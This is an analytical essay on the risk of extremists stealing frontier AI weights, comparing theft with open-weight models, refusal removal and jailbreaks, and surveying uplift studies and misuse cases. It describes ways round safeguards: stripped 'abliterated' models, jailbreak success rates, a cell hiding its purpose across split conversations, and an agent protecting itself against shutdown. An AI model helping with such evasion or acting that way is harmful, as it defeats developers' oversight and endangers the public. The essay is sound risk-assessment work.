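| H200, bought | $320,000–420,000 | |
| B200, bought | $400,000–500,000 | |

Renting is cheaper than buying for roughly the first year, but rental prices have been rising quickly. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* cites figures from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz showing H200 rents up 160% since January. In Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (2026), the median posted price of the newest generation of chips rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026. Even so, cost would not stop a serious group. RAND's $1 million budget for an OC3 attack would pay for a server and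 leave more than half unspent, though RAND meant that money for the attack itself. A lone professional with the OC2 budget of $10,000 could afford less than ten days of rental.

RAND's estimate of less than half a cent per thousand tokens applies to a machine that serves many people at once, so it is too low for a small group. If a single user generated 50 tokens a second on the Nebius server (an illustrative speed), a thousand tokens would cost about 24 cents. That is nearly 50 times RAND's figure, but still cheap for a group with a few serious questions.

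RAND lists two things a thief would need to run a stolen model, computing power and the architecture. The architecture probably isn't much of an obstacle, because an intruder who reaches the weights may well find the code that runs them nearby, and code is small enough to get past a limit on outbound data.

RAND's list leaves out several things that a company or government already has. One is software that divides the model among the eight chips and passes data between them. Free programs do this for open-weight models, but a secret model may have an unusual design that requires someone to adapt one of these programs or write a new one. The server also needs a suitable place to run, which is easier to provide in a workshop than in a flat. Such a machine is noisy and draws roughly 10 kilowatts at full load, about as much as several household ovens, all of which it gives off as heat.

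The hardest thing to find is probably a trusted person who can make all this work. One engineer with experience running large models might be enough, so the obstacle is much smaller than the one Aum Shinrikyo faced in biology. But a group that can choose only among believers, as Aum did, may not have even one such engineer. A patient amateur could learn by trial and error, because running a model gives quick feedback: a badly configured one produces nonsense or nothing.

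If the thief compressed the weights heavily, the group needs more hardware and expertise, because it must repair the model with further training, which takes much more memory than running it. Brown and colleagues used a billion tokens to repair their smaller model, about 0.01% of the data that went into the original. Repair takes little computation compared with building a model, but for a trillion parameters it would require more than one server and someone who knows how to train across many chips.

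RAND's claim is therefore nearly right for a state, which already has the staff and buildings. For a small clandestine group, it omits the need to recruit people and keep the operation secret. These requirements would stop some groups and delay others, but would do little to stop a group skilled enough to steal the weights.

### Rented computers and the risk of exposure

When a group rents a server, the provider has a name, a means of payment and a record of which machines the group used. Police who already suspect someone can ask for those records, and careful identity checks may deter customers who have something to hide.

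Spotting a stolen model is much harder without a prior suspicion. Many customers run language models on rented chips, and providers don't normally inspect what customers store. A single server is also a tiny order. CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars* mentions four contracts signed in one quarter, averaging more than $1 billion each, whereas an H200 server costs less than $400,000 a year to rent from Nebius. Checks for unusually large customers, who might be training a frontier model, would miss someone who only wants to run one.

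Rules on customer identification have a similar gap. In January 2024 the US Department of Commerce proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who train large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity. The proposal had not become a binding rule by mid-2025. It would not have covered an American group running a model that someone else had trained, because the identity checks applied only to foreign customers and the reports only to training. A requirement to identify everyone who rents a server with a terabyte of accelerator memory would fit this threat better, but it would also cover many ordinary businesses.

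Buying a server avoids the provider but costs about ten times a month's rent. It also leaves a record with the seller, and the group has to house the machine. As with Aum's buildings, these traces help only if someone investigates them.

### Recognising a stolen model

The watermark that Brown and colleagues tested holds 128 bits, enough to record the time and the data centre or server a copy came from. Adding it to one layer of a model took a tenth of a second. They then trained the model further, as a thief might, and recovered the message without errors. They did not test deliberate attempts to remove the watermark. Heavy compression of the kind they studied would also change the weights much more than light training does.

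Investigators need the weights to read such a watermark. If they can only send the model questions, they have to judge it by its behaviour. Rinberg and colleagues mention statistical tests that compare many answers from a suspect service with answers from a known model. These tests can show that two models are similar, but not where a particular answer came from. A thief who had trained away the model's refusals, or repaired it after compression, would also have changed some of its answers.

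Both methods work best against a thief who sells access to a model or posts it online. If a small group keeps the model on its own machine, nobody else can query it, so the developer might learn of the copy only after a raid or an attack. A watermark could still reveal which server the copy came from, and perhaps lead to an insider. The risk of being traced might deter an employee who wants to sell the weights and enjoy the money, but it would matter less to people who expect to die.

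### Why training secrets matter less to a small group

Limits on outbound data do not protect a developer's research. In their report on stolen know-how, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that some of the most valuable ideas are compact enough to leak in an overheard phone call. The report drew on a workshop of 20 experts, and the researchers identified 44 attack vectors, including careless conversations and conference talks.

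States have good reason to want these ideas. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. A country that stole such a method could use it in every model it trained afterwards, whereas stolen weights would give it only one model, which would become outdated. The report gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models rivalled leading American ones on several tests with about a tenth of the computing. DeepSeek said the computing for its final training run cost $5.6 million, but that figure excluded earlier research. Analysts estimate that the company spent well over $500 million on hardware, which is more than the low estimate of everything Aum owned.

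An extremist group that can't train a frontier model would have little use for such methods. It could try to sell them to a government, but that would bring it money and attention, not a model. The report also covers methods for running models more cheaply, which might help the group more. If it already had stolen weights, it could use one of these methods to fit the model on fewer chips.

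## What a stolen model could add to an attempt at mass killing

A group running a frontier model on its own server has a very knowledgeable assistant but doesn't yet have a weapon. The model could help the group make a biological or chemical weapon or attack infrastructure over a network, or it could work alone as an agent with orders to do harm. Specialists call this help uplift, which is how much a model raises a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools they could use. Most published measurements of uplift concern biology.

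### Novices in a laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran the largest public experiment, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people around Boston in the summer of 2025, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned half to use only the internet and half to use both the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks of four-hour sessions, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks, and they had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

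Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference too small to mean much. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, most clearly on growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3%. In an analysis they had not planned, Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI might have been a slight hindrance or a substantial help.

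So few participants succeeded that the trial was too small to settle the question. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Its results still make a very large effect from mid-2025 models unlikely. The companies' safety filters were switched off, so participants had something closer to a stolen model than to a public chatbot.

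One explanation for the low success rates is that participants lacked tacit knowledge, practical skill that is hard to put into words, such as seeing whether cells are healthy. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which fits this explanation. But when RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, read the participants' conversations, they found that the models had often given incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). They also found that models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This makes the trial less reassuring, because better models can correct bad advice much more easily than they can make up for a lack of practical skill.

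*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that the simplest path to biological misuse requires only basic laboratory skills, and that biosecurity specialists may be relying too heavily on people's inexperience to prevent it. The warning is fair, but only nine of the 153 novices in the trial completed the core tasks in eight weeks, and they worked in a laboratory that someone else had built and stocked. No one seems to have published a repeat of the trial with 2026 models.

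AI makes a much bigger difference when the work is done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems, some with models and some with only the internet. Those with models were 4.16 times as accurate, and they beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores. That comparison may be unfair to the experts, who had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The study was also small, with 47 participants from technical backgrounds and ten from outside science and engineering. The models alone often did better than the novices using them, so people who learn to use them well could gain more.

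### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic judges its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a known weapon with catastrophic potential and use it. It reaches CB-2 if it can replace the rare experts a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop a new one.

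In June 2026 Anthropic said it would treat Claude Mythos 5 as having CB-1 capabilities, though it found it hard to be fully confident either way. It concluded that the model fell short of CB-2, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic reached the same conclusions about Claude Opus 5 in July and, "with some uncertainty", about Mythos 5.1 in September. By Anthropic's own account, someone who stole one of these models would have something that could help with known weapons.

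For most of the tests with human experts, Anthropic used a version of Mythos 5 without its safeguards, which makes the results unusually relevant to theft. In one trial, five teams planned a catastrophic biological attack on paper. Each team had a biologist with a doctorate, an operations expert and an experienced user of language models, so they resembled a small funded group much more than the Boston novices did. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages. Uplift was highest in delivery and lowest in acquisition and production. Reviewers still found critical gaps in every plan.

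In another exercise, six teams used Mythos 5 to develop strategies for protecting a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three teams included specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. Two of the general teams beat all three specialist teams. The teams took 16 hours to do work that graders estimated would take 40 to 95 working days without AI. Anthropic considers this its strongest single piece of evidence that the model might meet CB-2. However, the exercise covered only one problem and six teams, and nobody tested the strategies in a laboratory or a field.

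The model also had weaknesses that would matter a great deal to a secret group. It proposed overoptimistic plans and retracted them only when challenged. It made arithmetic errors and presented invented quantities as confidently as real ones. Sometimes it identified a flaw in a request but carried out the request anyway. An expert can catch many of these errors, but a beginner might lose months to just one.

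Outsiders can't fully check the company's judgements. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that the model's CB-2 decision relies heavily on exercises that may have involved fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. A sample that small could make a model look either safer or more dangerous than it is.

### Why a funded group could gain more than novices

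The Boston trial was in some ways harder than a real attempt, because its participants worked alone, could not ask anyone for help and stopped after eight weeks. A funded group could divide the work among several scientists and continue for years. But the trial was also easier, because participants did not have to find premises and equipment or obtain dangerous material without attracting attention. Experts cited in Lianhe Zaobao's *AI让生物武器更易研发* say that laboratory work still takes professional skill, along with equipment and materials worth tens of thousands of dollars. A group with Aum Shinrikyo's money could easily afford that, though a student would struggle to.

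People who already have some expertise also seem to get more from the models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 helped users more the more they already knew. In Digi24's *Inteligența artificială, folosită în experimente cu virusuri periculoase*, Filippa Lentzos, who studies science and international security at King's College London, says AI amplifies existing expertise when organisations with the necessary resources use it. Experts in that report think such organisations are a more immediate risk than untrained individuals.

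A modest uplift for capable people can matter more than a large one for beginners. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a project has five steps, all of which must succeed, and AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at each step by 1.4 and a scientist's by 1.125.

| Who attempts it | Chance at each step | Chance of completing all five |
|---|---|---|
| Novice without AI | 20% | 0.03% |
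| Novice with AI | 28% | 0.17% |
| Scientists without AI | 80% | 33% |
| Scientists with AI | 90% | 59% |

AI makes the novice more than five times as likely to succeed, but the novice still almost always fails. The scientists' chance of success less than doubles, but it rises by 26 percentage points. A trial of novices could therefore produce almost no completed projects even if AI helped a funded group a great deal. Few groups that want to kill large numbers of people have such scientists, so the second half of the table applies to very few people.

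### Whether a model could have rescued Aum

One argument that AI could have made Aum's biological weapons work is that some of the cult's errors were basic, such as mass-producing a harmless strain of anthrax. A competent specialist might have noticed, but Aum couldn't consult one without risking exposure. A stolen model could give a group specialist advice without the group having to recruit someone who might go to the police. In *Overlooking the obvious*, an opinion article in Breaking Defense, Ryan Brobst of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, says AI advice might make attacks like Aum's much more deadly.

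The counterargument is that Aum failed at production, testing and delivery, which depend on more than information. Aum could make sarin in a laboratory but not in its factory. A model can help design a test of a biological product but can't carry it out. It also might not have corrected leaders who ignored warnings, since Mythos 5 tends to accept a user's framing of a problem.

Anthropic's trial supports the reply on production, where the teams reported the least help. It supports the reply less on delivery, where they reported the most, although they were judging plans on paper. A good model would probably have spared Aum some of its mistakes and helped it realise sooner that its biological programme was failing. That would have made Aum more dangerous, but the cult would still have had to build a working factory, and each mistake avoided would have left it facing another obstacle.

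### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Other companies control some of the remaining obstacles, and stealing a model doesn't remove those. The clearest example is the sale of synthetic DNA. Firms make DNA to order for researchers, who can assemble some viruses from it. Kallenborn and Ackerman cite Tonix, a biotechnology company that in 2017 synthesised horsepox, a virus that is harmless to humans but in the same family as smallpox. Suppliers that screen orders compare the requested sequences with those of dangerous organisms and check who the customer is before shipping.

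Removing a stolen model's refusals does not affect the checks that suppliers make on orders. A suspicious order can also give the police a name and address, which partly makes up for the developer's inability to monitor accounts once the weights are stolen. The United States recently imposed new rules on ordering synthetic DNA, and biosecurity experts gave them "tempered praise", according to a *Science* report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

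AI might also help people get past the screening. Anthropic tests whether its models can design DNA that would assemble into a dangerous virus and still pass suppliers' checks. Mythos 5 produced workable designs that passed at least one screening method for two of ten pathogens, which is below Anthropic's lower level of concern, set at all ten. Anthropic doubts that scores on this test translate directly into real-world success, but it concludes that its models can evade some of the checks, though not reliably.

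Screening also has no effect on a group that never orders DNA. Aum got its anthrax strain from a sympathiser, and chemical weapons don't require DNA. The equivalent safeguard for chemicals is watching for unusual purchases of ingredients. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, RAND argues that no single safeguard can stop people from using AI to develop weapons, and recommends combining such screening with restricted access, detection of misuse, and deterrence and response. Once a model has been stolen, restricting access to it has failed, so the other safeguards matter more.

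### Attacks on infrastructure

A group that wants civilisation to collapse might prefer to attack power, water or communications. Such attacks need no laboratory, and the model could do much more of the work itself. It could replace some of the hackers who find a way in and some of the engineers who understand how a particular plant works.

Infrastructure still depends on physical machinery and the people who repair it. A power cut of a few hours kills few people, but one that lasted for months across a continent could kill a great many. To kill on that scale, an attacker would have to keep systems down while their operators disconnected them, ran them by hand and replaced damaged parts. Small groups have already used AI to steal records, but they did not face this problem, because a theft succeeds as soon as the records are copied.

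Scale is another difficulty. Suppose a country has 20 separate electricity networks and an attacker has a 50% chance of disabling each one. The attacker would disable ten on average, which would be a disaster, but if the attempts were independent, the chance of disabling all 20 would be about one in a million. Shared software would make that much more likely, because if every network depended on the same program, one flaw might be enough to disable them all. A capable model could also search many networks at once, which would exhaust a small human team.

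Nuclear weapons are the extreme case, because states have already built the destructive power. Kallenborn and Ackerman think terrorists could not plausibly acquire enough nuclear weapons to threaten humanity's survival, so terrorists would have to exploit states' arsenals. Kallenborn and Ackerman describe two ways of doing this. Terrorists could break into the systems that control the weapons or warn of attack, then launch missiles or make a state believe it is under attack. They could also use political means, such as staging an attack and planting evidence that a rival state was responsible.

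These systems are among the best protected in the world, though Kallenborn and Ackerman note that many experts are less confident about some countries' controls than about those of the United States. A stolen model might help with the intrusion or produce convincing forgeries. But officers and political leaders would still have to believe the false alarm, probably during a crisis that the group did not create, and they have chosen not to launch after several earlier false alarms. The attempt would most likely fail at that stage, although the consequences would be enormous if this judgment is wrong.

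### Releasing an agent with orders to do harm

The group could also give the model a destructive goal, connect it to the internet and let it work without supervision. The model would then supply labor as well as technical knowledge. It can plan, write software and send messages around the clock, and several copies can divide a task between them. The group would also need fewer members, which leaves fewer people who could inform the police.

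The agent still needs computers. Running ten copies of a trillion-parameter model to protect itself against a shutdown would require about $310,000 a month for rented servers, or ten servers it could use without their owners noticing. Finding and keeping these machines would be much harder than copying the file, though an agent that could reliably break into data centres would mostly avoid this problem.

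To make anything physical, the agent must also hire people, deceive them or control machines, which brings back the problems of buying materials and testing products. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* says there is no public evidence that an AI agent has independently started a biological weapons project, obtained biological materials or released a pathogen. That refers to agents acting on their own initiative, and an agent with explicit orders from its owner has fewer steps to take. OpenAI's agents have hacked into a company's servers, which shows that the digital part of such a plan is realistic, but not that the manufacturing is.

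With today's models, the attempt would probably fail during a long project. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 recovered poorly when people pointed out its errors, and missed how mistakes accumulate in a programme with many steps. An unsupervised agent would have nobody to point out its errors. Better models may overcome these weaknesses, and a group that kept the weights could also improve the software around them.

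Kallenborn and Ackerman discuss the most extreme case, an artificial superintelligence that surpasses people at every mental task. In terrorist hands it might seize resources or exterminate humanity, and even one with a harmless goal could do so by accident. They point out that safety standards would do little because terrorists would ignore them. They expect the danger to depend on what building such a system requires. If it required a huge data centre, a radicalised insider would be the main worry. Theft makes the need for a data centre less of an obstacle, because someone who steals a finished system needs only enough machines to run it.

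*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) sorts futures in which AI leads to the death of almost everyone by who, if anyone, intended to kill. The categories, in order, are no intention, then intention by states, institutions, individuals and AI itself, and a scenario belongs in the first one that fits. If a group orders an AI agent to kill, the result counts as omnicide by individuals even if the agent does all the planning. A catastrophe also counts as intentional if someone meant to kill only some people and nearly everyone died. Aum and others who hoped to survive would therefore fall within the taxonomy if their plans killed nearly everyone.

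The taxonomy gives no probabilities for its stories, but they illustrate changes that could raise the risk. In the story about individuals, people commit atrocities in simulated worlds for entertainment, and real wishes to destroy humanity become more common. That would increase the number of groups that want mass death, which is the first factor in the formula for expected events. In the story about institutions, a robotics company releases pathogens after its robots have built and used the laboratory equipment. If such robots were widespread, they would remove much of the physical obstacle that now limits what a group could do with a stolen model.

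### The gap between mass casualties and extinction

An attack that killed 100,000 people would be among the worst acts of terrorism ever committed, but it would kill about one in 80,000 people worldwide. Even a weapon that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave eight million survivors. A model that makes an attack that kills 100,000 people more likely may therefore do almost nothing to make extinction possible.

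Disease is the weapon most likely to close this gap, because it spreads by itself. Kallenborn and Ackerman consider engineered microorganisms the only existing weapons with this potential that terrorists could plausibly make on their own. But natural limits on how diseases spread, and people's ability to respond, would make this very difficult. Ordinary microbiology would probably not be enough, so the group would need to create something new. That is closer to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold, which Mythos 5 did not meet, and even CB-2 concerns catastrophic harm rather than human extinction.

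Biological design tools are improving quickly. Stanford University and the Arc Institute said in August that AI had helped compose complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that 16 of the designs worked, according to Hindustan Times. The researchers used specialised biological models, not a general one like Claude. A virus that kills bacteria in a dish is also a long way from one that could spread through the human population despite efforts to stop it.

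Terrorists could contribute to extinction without a weapon of this kind. Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "existential spoiler" for an attack that stops people from preventing some other disaster. In their example, a terrorist sympathiser inside NASA sabotages a mission to deflect an asteroid heading for the Earth. The saboteur might need only modest skills, but the attack works only if the disaster is imminent and there is no time for a second attempt to prevent it. If terrorists disrupted a climate summit, for instance, governments could hold another one. A model could help such a group time its attack and understand the system it meant to sabotage, but the group would still need a separate disaster to exploit.

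An attack might also raise the risk of extinction through the reaction to it, which Kallenborn and Ackerman call systemic harm. If terrorists killed thousands of people with an engineered disease, governments might severely restrict biological research, which might leave scientists less prepared for a worse natural pandemic. A government might also hurriedly remove the safeguards from a powerful AI to hunt the attackers. The terrorists need not want either outcome. This route is the easiest for a group with limited abilities to begin but also the hardest for it to control, because the result depends almost entirely on how other people respond.

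### Guns and bombs as the likelier use

Terrorists kill thousands of people every year with conventional weapons. In the Breaking Defense article, Brobst argues that AI companies focus too much on weapons of mass destruction and that violent groups are more likely to use AI to improve ordinary attacks. He compares the Boston Marathon bombing, in which he counts five deaths, with the Oklahoma City bombing, which killed 168. He also compares the San Bernardino shooting, which killed 14, with the 2015 Paris attacks, which killed 130. He attributes the differences largely to knowledge, planning and logistics, all of which AI could supply.

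Four well-known cases can't show how much of the difference came from information, and the Paris attackers also had a larger team and an organisation behind them. But Brobst is probably right that a stolen model is more likely to be used for attacks with ordinary weapons than with biological ones, since ordinary weapons avoid most of the obstacles in biology and many attacks fail through incompetence. A model that corrected a few of the attackers' mistakes could lead to many deaths while staying far below its developer's threshold for catastrophic weapons.

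Help with conventional attacks is a weaker reason to fear the theft of frontier weights in particular. Advising on logistics or translating a weapons manual takes much less ability than designing a new pathogen, so a group has less to gain from stealing the best model available. Brobst wants companies to strengthen refusals on conventional weapons and to work with the police to identify suspicious accounts. Both measures could help with models that people use through a company's service, but neither would restrain a stolen copy.

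## Open-weight models, jailbreaks and other substitutes for theft

A violent group that wants a capable AI model can download one for free, or open an account with an AI company and try to trick the company's model into helping. Either is far easier than stealing a model from a laboratory. The marginal risk of a theft is therefore the chance of harm with the stolen model minus the chance of harm with the best of these substitutes.

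Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe with a downloaded model and would have a 1.5% chance with a stolen one. A successful theft would add half a percentage point, but most attempts fail. If the group has a 2% chance of getting the weights, an attempt raises its chance of causing the catastrophe by only 0.01 percentage points. An arrest would eliminate the 1% chance it already had, so an attempt would lower its overall chance if the risk of arrest is above 1%.

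If the downloaded model were useless for the group's purpose, the whole 1.5% would be marginal risk, and the group would have little to lose by attempting theft. How worrying theft is therefore depends heavily on how good the substitutes are.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many test results into a single score for each model. Between January and May 2026, the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months. The gap in score was about the same as the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

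*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 paper from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two leading Chinese models with older closed ones. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2, from the company Z.ai, did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one from five months earlier. AISI also tested the models on a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

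The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American equivalent of AISI, tested the same model. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) rates it level with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 on hacking. The gaps in the table are based on those models' release dates. The newest figure, for Z.ai's next model, comes from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Who measured | Published | Ability | Gap |
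|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | Overall | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | Overall | 4 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Overall, GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 | About 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |

AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its measurements show open-weight models catching up. Epoch AI uses different tests from AISI, so its later figure doesn't show that the gap has widened again.

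The real gap may be larger than the table suggests. *How far behind are open models* compares results on public and private tests, and concludes that the gap is almost twice as large as public tests indicate. If that applied to Epoch AI's four-month estimate, the true gap would be nearly eight months. Open-weight models also seem weakest at long tasks. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one.

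A lag of a few months can also mean a large gap in ability. CAISI measured how far models could get in turning known browser flaws into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, compared with 57% for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced two months before GLM-5.2 came out. When AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a newer open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, it didn't achieve the most serious outcome on any of 41 such flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The best closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20.

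Open-weight models can still be used to do harm. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned the security fixes in six Firefox releases into working attacks before users received the updates. This cost roughly $1,000 per release, which is the entire budget of an OC1 attacker on RAND's scale.

Distillation may help keep the gap small. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic accuses Z.ai of training on Claude's answers and of targeting American models' hacking skills before it released GLM-5.3. As a competitor, Anthropic has an interest in making this accusation. It also says its own experiments show that such copying can pass on dangerous abilities even when the copied answers contain little about dangerous subjects. Copying does not transfer the original model's safeguards.

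A group still needs hardware to run the model it downloads. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, so even at one byte per parameter it would need three eight-chip servers, whereas a stolen trillion-parameter model could run on one. Smaller models avoid this expense but are further behind the frontier. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind it.

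### Refusals on a downloaded model

Removing a downloaded model's refusals can be cheap. In 2023 the researcher Simon Lermen and two colleagues cut the refusal rate of a 70-billion-parameter model to about 1% for less than $200. Removing refusals from larger models is harder, but researchers have since done it with a trillion-parameter model.

Many people never need to remove a model's refusals themselves, because they can download a version from someone who already has. Peter Garraghan, founder of the security company Mindgard, told CBS News that every open-weight model has such a version. Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under the word "abliterated", though some may be duplicates or work badly. Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of the internet, knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published a test of how well its refusals resist removal.

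Some models help without any alteration. The safety nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its hacking tasks or its biology tasks that could serve either peaceful or harmful ends. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 declined most hacking requests that stated a malicious purpose, but never refused to build attacks when the request didn't state one. The two sets of results are consistent if SaferAI's tasks also left the purpose unstated.

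### What models will tell a would-be terrorist

Tech Against Terrorism has also tried to measure how readily models help with terrorism. In a pilot published in July 2026, it graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models, 23 of them open-weight. The questions covered 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse on its list. Each test was one written question and one answer, with no jailbreak and no second attempt. The questioner stated a wish to cause harm, gave no purpose, or claimed to be a researcher.

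Almost a third of the responses counted as uplift, meaning they went beyond what a competent person could gather from public sources in a similar time. The testers estimated this by automatically running equivalent web searches and comparing the results with the responses.

The models refused outright 57% of the time. In another 15% of responses, they warned that the request was dangerous and then answered it. They complied with 17% of requests when the stated purpose was harm and 42% when it was research, although the technical content was the same. They refused about 80% of questions about explosives but helped with roughly two-thirds of those about planning and avoiding detection. Two models that third parties had already modified to remove refusals complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

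Tech Against Terrorism reasonably calls these figures lower bounds, since a real user could rephrase a question or keep asking. But "almost a third" is an average of widely varying results from models of very different sizes, including the two stripped ones, so it is not the chance that someone using a leading chatbot would get dangerous help. Claude and Falcon3, an open-weight model from Abu Dhabi, ranked safest. The figures also count answers that beat a web search, a much lower bar than in the Boston laboratory trial, where people had to make something work.

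### The price of a jailbreak

A group could instead try to get past the safeguards of a closed model. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) estimated what this costs. In July 2026 their team at FAR.AI, a safety research organisation, tested four leading models in five areas: chemical weapons, biological weapons, radiological and nuclear weapons, explosives, and hacking. They called a jailbreak universal if it succeeded more than 75% of the time in at least one area.

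| Model | Universal jailbreaks in 1,000 random attempts | In 500 attempts guided by experts | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

Timm and colleagues point out that terrorists who fail with one model can try others. A group needs only one capable model with weak safeguards, so a careful developer can't protect the public on its own. However, the group may have to use a less capable model.

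The prices cover only the search, using tools the researchers had already built, so a beginner would have to spend more. Results also differed between areas. With expert guidance, the researchers found no universal jailbreak for biological weapons in Grok 4.5, though they had found ten in the previous version. They did not test attacks that adapt to a model's responses, which are often more powerful, so the zeros for Claude and GPT don't prove that those models are secure.

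### Detection, bans and restricted access

Someone who jailbreaks a hosted model also risks being noticed by the company. In its misuse report, Anthropic describes five cases, most of which it found in May 2026, in which people used Claude for research that could support biological weapons. All of these people were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm, but the cases are still the best public evidence of what monitoring can do.

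One case began when a filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that served dozens of researchers in countries where it doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts and told the authorities. The operator returned within days, and later changed the platform to send biology questions to models that were less likely to refuse.

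In another case, a researcher studying how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Filters on the stronger models blocked this kind of work, so all the exchanges took place on some of Anthropic's weakest models. Anthropic thinks these gave mostly clerical help.

The filters blocked less in the remaining cases. In about an hour, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on the virus family that includes smallpox. The filters allowed this because the proposal was about weakening a virus. Two toxin projects also went ahead with little interference. Anthropic had designed the filters to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were experts working on new molecules that could become medicines.

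Bans evidently don't keep out a determined user with false identities and a reseller. A scientist who loses an account can open another, but an extremist also risks being reported to the police, which could end a terrorist plot. Monitoring therefore deters extremists more than the platform operator's quick return after a ban suggests.

Anthropic concludes that the only safe way to offer frontier biological abilities is through programmes for users it has vetted. It already keeps its Mythos models from the general public. Such access can also be withdrawn. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* mentions that US officials allowed a limited return of the Mythos models after earlier restrictions. A group without a credible institution behind it would struggle to pass the vetting, but some people will get around it, as forum members did when they reached Mythos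 Preview through a contractor.

### What extremists have done with AI

So far, extremists have used AI mostly for text and images. Yeo (2026) writes in *When AI Agents Recruit* that a media outlet that supports the Islamic State appears to have used AI in 2023 to transcribe and translate the announcement of a leader's death. The group has also presented news in several languages with AI-generated announcers, and far-right extremists have used AI to generate racist memes.

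Chatbots have also reinforced the beliefs of a few individuals. In Britain, Jaswant Singh Chail formed a romantic attachment to one that encouraged his wish to kill Queen Elizabeth II. In 2024, Singapore detained two teenagers who had pledged allegiance to the Islamic State after long conversations with chatbots. Yeo thinks the chatbots amplified views these people already held, and found no evidence that any organisation had systematically used chatbots to radicalise people.

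By July 2026, Tech Against Terrorism had recorded more than 30 plots or attacks in which someone used AI for practical help, as the Palm Springs bomber did when he researched explosives. It links these cases to more than 70 deaths. That total includes any deaths that would have happened even if the attacker had used a search engine instead.

The most technically ambitious case in Anthropic's report involves a cell in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles. Its members used several copies of Claude in place of software engineers, with one writing code and another checking it. They hid the purpose of the work and divided it between conversations. Claude's safeguards blocked many but not all of their requests. The cell test-fired a rocket, which apparently failed, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. Anthropic banned the accounts, but by then the cell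 had built simulation software that worked without Claude.

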